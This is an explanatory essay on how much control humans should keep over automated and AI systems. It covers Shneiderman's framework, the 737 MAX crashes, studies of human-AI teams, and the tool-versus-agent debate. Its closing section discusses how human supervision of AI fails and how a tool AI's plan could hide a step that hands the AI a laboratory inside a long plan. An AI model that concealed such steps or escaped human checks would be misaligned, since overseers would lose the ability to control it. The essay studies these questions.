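Shneiderman wants high levels of both automation and human control for complicated tasks that engineers don't fully understand and that people do in varying circumstances. His most familiar example is the phone camera. The screen previews the picture and updates smoothly as the user moves or zooms in. The camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. The user decides what to photograph and when, can turn the flash on or off or leave it to the camera, and can adjust the brightness or crop the picture afterward.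 When the camera focuses on a nearby bush instead of the person behind it, a user who knows how can tap on the person to correct it.

The user keeps control here because they can see the camera's mistake before it matters and correct it in a second. Shneiderman generalizes this in his design rules, which are to keep the relevant objects and actions visible, make actions quick and reversible, acknowledge each action, and show progress until the task is complete.

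He also works through four designs for a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients:

- A simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation or control.
- A more automated pump chooses the dose from body sensors and the time of day, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels.
- A trigger lets the patient ask for a dose. To prevent overdoses, it typically locks for 6 to 10 minutes after each one and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours.
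- A combined design keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose a dose suited to the patient and the illness. It explains its limits to the patient, and staff in a control center watch over hundreds of pumps.

The combined pump is the best argument for having both high automation and human control, because the patient knows how much it hurts and the machine has better information about how much of the drug is safe. It also shows that "human control" can involve different people, since the patient controls the request and the hospital supervises the pumps.

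Shneiderman's goal for 2040 is a car with high automation and high human control, but he expects drivers to have less to do as safety features improve. Regional centers, like air traffic control centers, would manage thousands of cars and change speed limits with the weather. He also says computers can take more control of a task as its surroundings become standardized, as happened with elevators, which once had human operators. His preference for human control therefore depends partly on how well engineers understand a task. Someone who expects engineers to fully understand driving soon could accept his whole framework and still predict cars without drivers.

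### Too much automation, too much control

Shneiderman marks two danger zones at the edges of his diagram, one of them for excessive automation. His main example of it is MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX that relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without the pilots asking for it. Two of the planes crashed. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed MCAS could not fail, so the manual didn't describe it and pilots weren't trained to override it.

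Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have prevented. Shneiderman regards such "human mistakes" as design failures and would prevent them with interlocks, devices that block an action under specified conditions. A breathalyzer can stop a drunk driver from starting a car. Train control systems prevent engineers from speeding around curves. Pilots can reverse a jet engine's thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F.

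An interlock on an oven door overrides the person, so Shneiderman doesn't want to maximize human control in every respect. But the interlock follows a fixed rule that the person can learn in advance, and it doesn't depend on inferring whether the person really wants to open the door.

### Can designers vary the two separately?

The old scale looks about right for any single decision. Either the camera chooses the focus or the user does. But taking a picture involves many decisions, so the camera can score highly on both dimensions. It makes the tedious decisions, while the user makes the ones they care about and can reverse most of the rest. More automation can therefore give people more control over the result, even though they make fewer decisions.

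This depends on the person having the time and attention to use an override. A photographer has both, but a supervisor watching thousands of cars may be unable to notice which one needs stopping, even with the authority to stop any of them. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) of his 2022 book describes his aim as the most automation that still permits the highest level of human supervision. The word "still" suggests that, beyond some point, more automation does come at the expense of supervision.

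Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers need objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to particular tasks. Until they have them, where to place a car or pump on his diagram is a matter of judgment. The lack of measures also makes the framework hard to test, because if a system that seemed to offer high control fails, a defender can always say that the control wasn't really high.

Missy Cummings, then director of Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, said in a 2020 article carried by the NZ Herald that Shneiderman's claim to offer a fresh perspective "simply is not true", though she uses his interface ideas in her design classes. She thinks the degree of collaboration between people and machines should depend on how uncertain the system is and how much is at stake. She points out that nuclear reactors are highly automated because people often can't react fast enough to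 push in the control rods.

Shneiderman and Cummings agree about control rods, which Shneiderman counts among his exceptions. Their general views may also be similar. Shneiderman distinguishes well-understood tasks from poorly understood ones, a distinction close to Cummings's idea of uncertainty, and he separates film recommendations from medical decisions and pacemakers by how much harm a mistake can do. But Cummings offers a rule for deciding how much people should be involved, while Shneiderman mostly gives designers a target and a list of exceptions.

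The HFES review supports Cummings on novelty. The reviewer, who liked the book, wrote that human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had made many of its points for 40 years. That reduces the credit Shneiderman deserves for these points but doesn't make him wrong, and the reviewer thought computer scientists in particular needed to hear them. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, broadly agreed with Shneiderman's argument. She saw "some imperfections" in the framework but said she didn't "know anything better."

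### Four design choices

In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman turns the framework into four choices between ways of imagining a machine. He objects to the options in the left-hand column because they model computers on people or make the machine's independence the goal.

| Common aim | Shneiderman's preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent: software that thinks like a person | Supertool: powerful automation that extends what its user can do | Phone camera |
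| Teammate: a machine that behaves like a cooperative colleague | Tele-bot: a device that a person operates, often from a distance | Surgical robot, drone |
| Assured autonomy: a system that designers trust to run itself | Control center: a place where people supervise automated work | Control room for NASA's Mars rovers |
| Social robot: a machine with a human appearance or manner | Active appliance: a machine that senses and acts without imitating anyone | Thermostat, dishwasher |

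A surgical robot has plenty of automation, but its purpose is to let a surgeon make finer incisions in organs that are hard to reach. In his slides *Human-Centered AI* (2021), Shneiderman notes that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot tells patients that the surgeon, not the robot, performs the operation. Designers who think of the robot as a tool are more likely to work on how steadily it follows the surgeon's hands and how clearly the surgeon can see, while those who think of it as a teammate might try to give it opinions about the operation.

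The appliance example is less convincing. Engineers might build a home robot to clear an older person's dinner table and load the dishwasher, but Shneiderman would rather put a small dishwasher in or beside the table so that the person can slide the plates in themselves. He thinks waiting for a robot erodes people's agency. That is plausible for people who can manage the plates, but those who can't may need the robot to go on living at home.

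In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Gloria Andrada questions whether supertools always extend their users' abilities. People who get more done with a device may have handed an ability over to it, and some evidence suggests that satellite navigation can weaken people's sense of direction. A navigation app does well by Shneiderman's standards because it shows the route on a map and lets the driver choose another. Andrada agrees with him that good interfaces matter, but she wants designers to find out how each technology affects its users' minds before calling it an amplification. She also doubts that every culture values self-reliance as highly as he does.

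### The debates with Pattie Maes

Shneiderman preferred tools over agents long before current AI systems existed. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences, and Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published excerpts in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

Maes wanted software that learned its user's habits, took the initiative and kept working while the user did something else. One of her group's agents sold secondhand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9, and hold out until near the end of a two-month deadline. The agent would haggle with other students' agents. Maes argued that the web was too big and changeable for anyone to lay it out on a screen, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. She said she wouldn't want to fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

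Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and see the effect at once. He showed a program that displayed films as dots on a chart, with sliders to narrow them down. When a version of the software displayed the records of 4,700 young offenders, unexpected lines appeared. His team suspected a bug, but when they clicked on the dots, they found groups of people who had been arrested in drug raids and had gone into treatment plans together. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. This argument has since weakened, because machine learning routinely finds patterns that no programmer anticipated. His other argument doesn't depend on what software can find. CHI (1997), the host of the second debate, summarized it as the claim that most people want control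 and a sense of accomplishment.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents would complement visual interfaces, and that users should be able to hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" about software that adapts to its user. He had no objection to adaptation the user doesn't notice, as when a car engine adjusts to the temperature while the driver just steps on the gas. They still disagreed about whether software should take the initiative in matters the user would notice.

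During the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to photograph them, and most of the pictures came out blurred because it focused on whatever was in a small area at the center of the frame, usually the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman partly blamed himself, for not explaining this, and partly Wexelblat, as the user. He thought the manufacturer might also be at fault because the design gave too little feedback. The phone camera he praised in 2020 fixes this problem by showing where it is focusing and letting the user move the focus.

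UIST's *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026) announced another debate between the two for November 4, 2026. The organizers believed neither side had won. Direct manipulation remained the basis of touchscreens and creative tools, while Maes's agents became common under other names, such as recommender systems and copilots.

### Who is responsible

Shneiderman told an audience in 1997 that responsibility would be the central issue, and he makes the same argument about AI in his 2021 essay. People have to be able to anticipate what automation will do because they, not the machine, are responsible for the outcome. A court can make a driver or a manufacturer pay damages, but it can't hold a car liable. Shneiderman worries that calling a machine autonomous gives the people behind it an excuse to avoid responsibility.

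Machines can't be liable, but this doesn't settle which people should be, or mean that the user must be in control. An airbag's manufacturer can be held liable for it even though nobody operates it. Holding users responsible can even be unjust if they lack real control. The pilots of the 737 MAX were in charge of their planes but didn't know about the software they needed to override. Liability is therefore a better argument for ensuring that someone can reconstruct what happened than for requiring a person to approve each step.

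Shneiderman has proposals for this as well, and they apply to fully automatic systems too:

- Engineers should test their software, check training data for bias and keep audit trails. He wants the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder in every robot.
- Managers should build a safety culture, in which staff report failures and near misses and review boards study them.
- Independent bodies, including regulators, auditors and insurers, should inspect and certify the results. Shneiderman distinguishes systems that people trust from those that deserve it, and he relies on outsiders to tell them apart.

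Shneiderman takes most of these ideas from civil aviation. Records are most useful when people can undo the damage. After trading algorithms caused sudden crashes in financial markets, for instance, managers with good logs could often repair much of the harm. Records can't reverse a fatal accident, though they may help prevent another.

### AI agents in 2026

Shneiderman remains critical of agents now that companies sell them widely. The abstract of his March 2026 keynote at CHIIR (2026), a conference on information retrieval, describes generative AI as "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed". A week after the talk, Shneiderman (2026) told his mailing list in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* that only people have intentions and that any computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He thinks the word "agent" has raised computers to the level of people and caused many misconceptions.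 Researchers who use the word in Russell's technical sense, which covers thermostats, don't claim that computers are on the level of people, but the public usually understands the word in its everyday sense.

The information scientist Chirag Shah replied that "just a tool" is correct but may understate what is at stake, and he preferred the word "supertool". He thinks that because companies deploy AI systems as if they had agency, the systems, unlike a hammer, change what people think they know, reduce their motivation to learn and make it harder to see who is accountable.

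In the keynote, Shneiderman also proposed a new interface for ChatGPT. Users would still start by typing a request, but beside it they would see a panel of goals, styles, tones and formats to choose from. ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, and he says most users don't know about them. People recognize an option more easily than they recall it, so a visible menu should help them work out what they want. AI could set the defaults and make recommendations, while the user refined the request and remained responsible for the result.

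This is a sensible way to improve a conversation, and probably better than an empty text box. It helps less when someone gives an agent a task and comes back hours later, because the agent makes most of its choices after the user has finished with the panel. Ryen White, a researcher who has argued that agents will transform search, wrote to Shneiderman after the talk that he found questions of control especially interesting now that AI could take on long, complex tasks.

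## Do people stay in control of highly automated systems, and does it help?

Shneiderman wants people to have high control over highly automated machines, and much of the case against autonomy assumes that this would produce better results. Researchers can test this assumption by checking whether people notice a machine's mistakes in time to correct them, and whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. The evidence on both questions varies a lot between tasks, but it is less favorable to the critics of autonomy than they might have hoped.

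### Why supervision is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem mainly in industrial plants, where automatic systems run the process and an operator watches over them. Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, yet they leave those operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

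People are bad at monitoring. Experiments have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some managers make operators keep a log of readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

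Taking over is also hard because an operator's skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years monitoring may no longer be one. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an emergency may have to act at once. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills.

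If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more into account, nobody can check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But engineers may have installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for those decisions, and Bainbridge concluded that the operator then has "an impossible task".

She suggested several remedies:

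- Operators should practice, either by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because they give operators the fewest chances to step in.
- Automatic systems should fail in obvious ways.
- If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.
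- If a failure develops within seconds, the response should be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable, and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

Shneiderman could accept all of this, but Bainbridge's argument is a problem for his control centers, where a few people would supervise many machines. It matters much less for his example of the phone camera, whose user takes part in every picture and so stays in practice. An AI agent that works for hours and rarely makes mistakes is closer to the automated plant than to the camera.

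### What happened on the 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes both flights in detail.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added MCAS, software that would push the nose back down by moving the stabilizer, a surface on the tail. It worked as follows:

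1. MCAS became active if the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and a sensor showed that the plane was meeting the air at too steep an angle.
2. It then moved the stabilizer to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on their control wheels.
4. If the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

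The plane had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. If that sensor was faulty, its reading might stay high, and the cycle could repeat until someone extended the flaps or cut electric power to the stabilizer.

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a MAX. The repair shop had miscalibrated it, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), somebody should have checked it after installation. On the next flight it read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, traveling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized what was happening and told the crew to use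 two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely, and the captain reported the warnings but didn't mention the switches.

The next morning, a different crew took off in the same plane and got the same false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, the pilots brought it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each push, but their last corrections did not fully offset MCAS, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

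On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, 59 degrees above the right one. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to fly level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief electric movements of the stabilizer, which suggests that the motor had been reconnected. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

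### Too much autonomy, a bad sensor design or hidden automation?

The sensor design was the most direct fault. On all three flights the two sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees or more, so software that compared them could have stayed inactive. Boeing had a warning about this in 2015, when one of its employees who represented the federal regulator asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

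Boeing also hid the automation from the pilots who were supposed to supervise it. In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the regulator to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the regulator agreed. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the planes.

Boeing still relied on pilots as the backup, and assumed in its safety assessment that they would quickly recognize and correct an unwanted movement of the stabilizer. To check this, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore didn't have to deal with the shaking column and conflicting instruments that came with the real failure. Even so, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one Boeing test pilot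 took more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds. This is very close to the problem Bainbridge described, except that the pilots also didn't know what they were monitoring.

Telling the pilots about the system might not have been enough. A third pilot saved the plane on the first Lion Air flight, but he was free to help because he didn't have to fly it. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches and still crashed. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Indonesia's investigators identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air accident and thought that removing any one of them would have made the crash less likely or less severe.

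"Too much autonomy" is the weakest of the three explanations. MCAS followed a fixed rule, so by the Defense Science Board's 2016 definition it was automated rather than autonomous. A more capable system might have been safer. One designed along Russell's lines would have treated 20 corrections from the pilots as strong evidence that they didn't want what it was doing. MCAS was invisible and its effects were hard to reverse, so the crashes are better evidence for Shneiderman's design rules than for the broader claim that machines should make fewer decisions.

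### Are people and AI better together?

The best evidence on how often human supervision helps comes from experiments that measure people alone, AI alone and the two together, since crashes show only how supervision can fail. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons in total.

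They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 puts the average of one group at about the 74th percentile of the other, and a g of −0.23 puts it at about the 41st.

People working with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On average, then, an organization that cared only about measured performance should have let the better of the two work alone.

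The results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. For decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). For creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it performed better (+0.19), but there were only 34 comparisons and the gain could have been due to chance.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse (−0.54). One group of researchers had used the same setup for several tasks, with these results:

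| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI's suggestion about one is wrong. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for overruling the AI, and will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

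In more than 95% of the systems analyzed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This arrangement is what people usually mean by keeping a human in control, and the results are evidence against it as a general way to improve accuracy. They are much weaker evidence against Shneiderman's phone camera, where the person and the machine do different parts of the job. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this, and they showed a small gain (+0.22) that was too uncertain to be strong evidence of a benefit.

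### What changed with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older systems that made classifications or predictions. In October 2026, the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies.

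| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Comparisons with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern held in an almost entirely different set of studies. People did better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

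The newer data are also more informative about dividing the work. People and AI together did better against both standards when they handled different parts of a task. People also gained more when the AI explained its output, whereas explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. These results are encouraging for Shneiderman, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the comparisons are exploratory. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways, and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

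Fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI working alone. Most researchers are still asking whether AI helps people, but the dispute over autonomy depends at least as much on whether people help AI. The agents that compiled the data could also have made mistakes, though a model from another company checked the numbers taken from 30 papers and found no errors.

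Keeping a person involved could still be worthwhile if it prevents a rare, serious failure. Suppose a company uses a program to check 1,000 hotel reviews and, by the figures above, giving a person the final say causes 40 extra mistakes. The company might accept those mistakes to prevent one failure that would do more harm than all 40, such as a fault that made the program reject every genuine review. But the person would have to notice the fault, and Bainbridge gives good reasons to doubt that someone who has approved thousands of correct answers would. Experiments on ordinary tasks rarely include such a failure, so they can't measure how often people would catch one.

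### Breast screening with a human reader

A large Swedish trial gives the best recent evidence for keeping people involved in the work. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system sent some scans to one radiologist and some to two, and helped them find suspicious areas.

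Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the standard group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so women without cancer were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI support. The radiologists also had less reading to do.

The main question was whether more women in the AI group would later be diagnosed with a cancer that screening had missed. There were 1.55 such cases per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 12% fewer, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand that up to 20% more would count as no worse, so the AI met that standard, but they couldn't conclude that it had reduced these cancers.

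Critics of autonomy can fairly cite this trial, because a radiologist still read every scan. But the AI chose which scans got a second reading, so it directed human attention rather than helping only when asked. The trial shows that radiologists did better with AI than without it, as people in the experiments usually did. It doesn't show that they did better than the AI would have done alone, because it had no group in which only the AI read the scans.

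### Diagnosis without a doctor

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, worked alone. It coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. In a study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, it was right in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians who could look things up were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

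The study didn't include the specialists or whole teams who would normally handle cases as difficult as the journal's, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This makes the gap on emergency cases more informative than the larger gap. Much of the system's accuracy came from the underlying models, so the system should improve as they do. The study was a simulation that didn't measure patient outcomes, and Microsoft plans a hospital study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

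What would a doctor with the final say add? Take 100 of the difficult cases, and suppose the doctor has a 36% chance of being right in each. If the doctor overrules the system in 20 cases picked at random, the expected number of correct diagnoses falls from 83 to about 74:

80 × 0.83 + 20 × 0.36 = 73.6

If the doctor somehow overrules the machine in exactly the 17 cases where it is wrong, the number rises to about 89. The doctor's contribution therefore depends on knowing when the machine is wrong, which is a different skill from making the diagnosis. A doctor can also do things the study didn't score, such as examining a real patient or finding out which risks that patient would accept. Giving doctors those tasks looks more promising than asking them to approve each diagnosis.

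### Cars without drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

Driving suits full automation for the reasons Bainbridge gave. A passenger asked to watch the road and take over if needed would soon stop paying attention, and would then have a second or two to understand the situation. Waymo avoids this problem by not relying on a human driver to take over. Its figures don't show how its cars would compare with an attentive driver who had good automatic braking, which is closer to what Shneiderman recommends.

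The cars have also made mistakes that few people would make. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

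These incidents fit Russell's worry about machines that keep following an instruction after circumstances have changed. They also show that people can control a fleet without controlling any single car. Officials looked at a pattern of mistakes and withdrew permission for one kind of road. They didn't need to judge each maneuver, and no passenger had to take the wheel. But they could do this only because the first mistakes were harmless and the cars stayed off the freeway when Waymo instructed them to.

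### Withdrawing oversight in stages

A pilot program in Utah takes another approach to supervision, reducing it as the machine handles more cases. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the safeguards in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. Each of the next 400 is reviewed by a physician afterward, and after that only a weekly sample is reviewed.

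If a fraction p of prescriptions are wrong, the chance that the first 100 are all right is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. If 3% are wrong, that chance is about 5%, so a clean record over 100 prescriptions makes error rates above 3% unlikely but doesn't rule out lower ones. A clean record over 500 lowers that limit to about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne cream, where most mistakes would be mild and reversible, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 500.

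The calculation assumes that the physician notices every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones. The first assumption gets weaker as errors become rarer, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. The short list of treatments limits the harm even if the physician misses an error. It works like Shneiderman's interlocks, except that it restricts the machine instead of the person.

### Which tasks suit which arrangement

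Together, the experiments and cases suggest a rough guide:

| Kind of task | Arrangement that looks best | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that develop in seconds | Automatic response, with heavy testing beforehand | Bainbridge's account of industrial plants |
| Decisions that people make better than the machine | The machine advises and a person decides | Identifying birds |
| Decisions that the machine makes better, with clear right answers | The machine decides, and people set limits and review patterns of error | Fake reviews, city driving |
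| Work that splits into parts with different strengths | People and machines each do their own part | Breast screening |
| Writing, design and other creative work | A person directs and the machine fills in | Creative tasks in the 2024 analysis, though the gain was uncertain |

The cases in the middle row are the difficult ones for the argument against autonomy, and they are likely to become more common. In the 2026 analysis, AI alone clearly outperformed people on decisions and did about as well as they did on creative tasks. As models improve, more decisions will resemble spotting fake reviews rather than identifying birds. The argument for giving a person the final say will then depend less on accuracy and more on who should choose the goals and who is responsible for the result.

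Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't measure whether people keep their skills after working with AI for years. If Bainbridge is right that unused skills fade, a hospital where radiologists read fewer scans may eventually have fewer people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

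## Can a useful tool avoid becoming an agent?

A program can give good advice without acting on it, and several researchers have worked out ways that might limit even a very capable program to that role. Keeping it there is harder, because anyone can turn an adviser into an agent by carrying out whatever it recommends or by connecting it to software that does. The case for tool AI therefore depends on what people lose by keeping a person between advice and action, and on whether that person checks the advice.

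### Russell's two arguments

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2019, Russell rejected the idea that researchers could avoid the risks of AI by building tools for specific purposes.

His first argument was that narrow work produces general methods. To get computers to read handwriting, researchers trained programs on labeled examples instead of writing special rules, such as that an S is a curvy line with three bends and no loops. Yann LeCun, then at AT&T, invented convolutional neural networks for the very narrow task of reading the words and figures on checks. The general technique that grew out of his work has largely solved object recognition, speech recognition and machine translation.

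This is a good argument about how techniques spread. A field that built only tools would still discover methods that other people could use to build agents. But it doesn't make the check reader dangerous, because a bank can run one for thirty years and it will never do anything except read checks.

Russell also argued that many effective tools are already agents. A Go program perceives the board and chooses a move. He saw no way to build a robot that mows the lawn, or looks after the dog while its owner is out, without having it perceive and act too.

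A lot depends on his definition of an agent, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. A Go program acts only on the board, and no move in Go disables an off switch. The household robot is a better example, because it moves among people and nobody would buy one that asked permission before every step. It shows that some useful products have to act on their own. Most advocates of tool AI could accept that and still deny that the most capable systems have to do so.

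Russell took "tool AI" to mean AI built for one particular job. The best-known proposal for tool AI instead described a system that could be completely general but would only report its conclusions.

### Reporting a plan instead of carrying it out

That proposal came in 2012 from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* reviewed the organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to work out a safe objective for a superintelligent agent. Karnofsky thought such an agent would have a more than 90% chance of leading to disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He suggested building a machine that does not itself take actions.

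In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user along with its likely results and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, displays the best-scoring route, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, because software generally scores its options before acting on any of them. They could then build a very intelligent program without writing the instructions that execute its plans.

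One objection is that a good enough plan may include an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes the most effective use of the user's resources, which include the AI itself. Someone who asks how to cure a disease might be told to give the AI a laboratory and let it run. Karnofsky's design would at least show this plan to a person, who could refuse it. But the person would have to notice the important step, which a 400-step plan might describe as installing some scheduling software.

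Suppose the person carries out every recommendation without thinking about it. The results are the same as if the program had acted by itself, only slower. The person can still stop, which is of some use in an emergency if they are still paying attention.

A second difference remains even if nobody checks the program's advice. As long as the developer doesn't train the program on what happens after people take its advice, training doesn't reward it for influencing them. If developers retrained a navigation app to maximize the share of drivers who follow its directions, it would be a different product, even if the screen looked the same.

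Karnofsky also considered that people might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone in that much of a hurry would also ignore a theory of safe objectives, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. That is a fair answer to the organization he was reviewing, but it doesn't show that tools could compete with agents.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

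Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a useful tool can't avoid becoming an agent, because agents will get better results and learn better.

The argument about results starts from the delay a person adds. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, no improvement to the machine can make the whole process more than 1/h times as fast. If h is one half, the limit is twice the original speed. A trading firm that kept a person in every decision would be held to this limit and would lose to a firm that didn't.

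People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people picked among their suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

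A less obvious argument is that a program can learn more efficiently if it chooses its own data. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it learns from tests that somebody else ran at random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand of them. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, which takes about ten. Some skills are nearly impossible to learn from other people's data. For example, a record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional, and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

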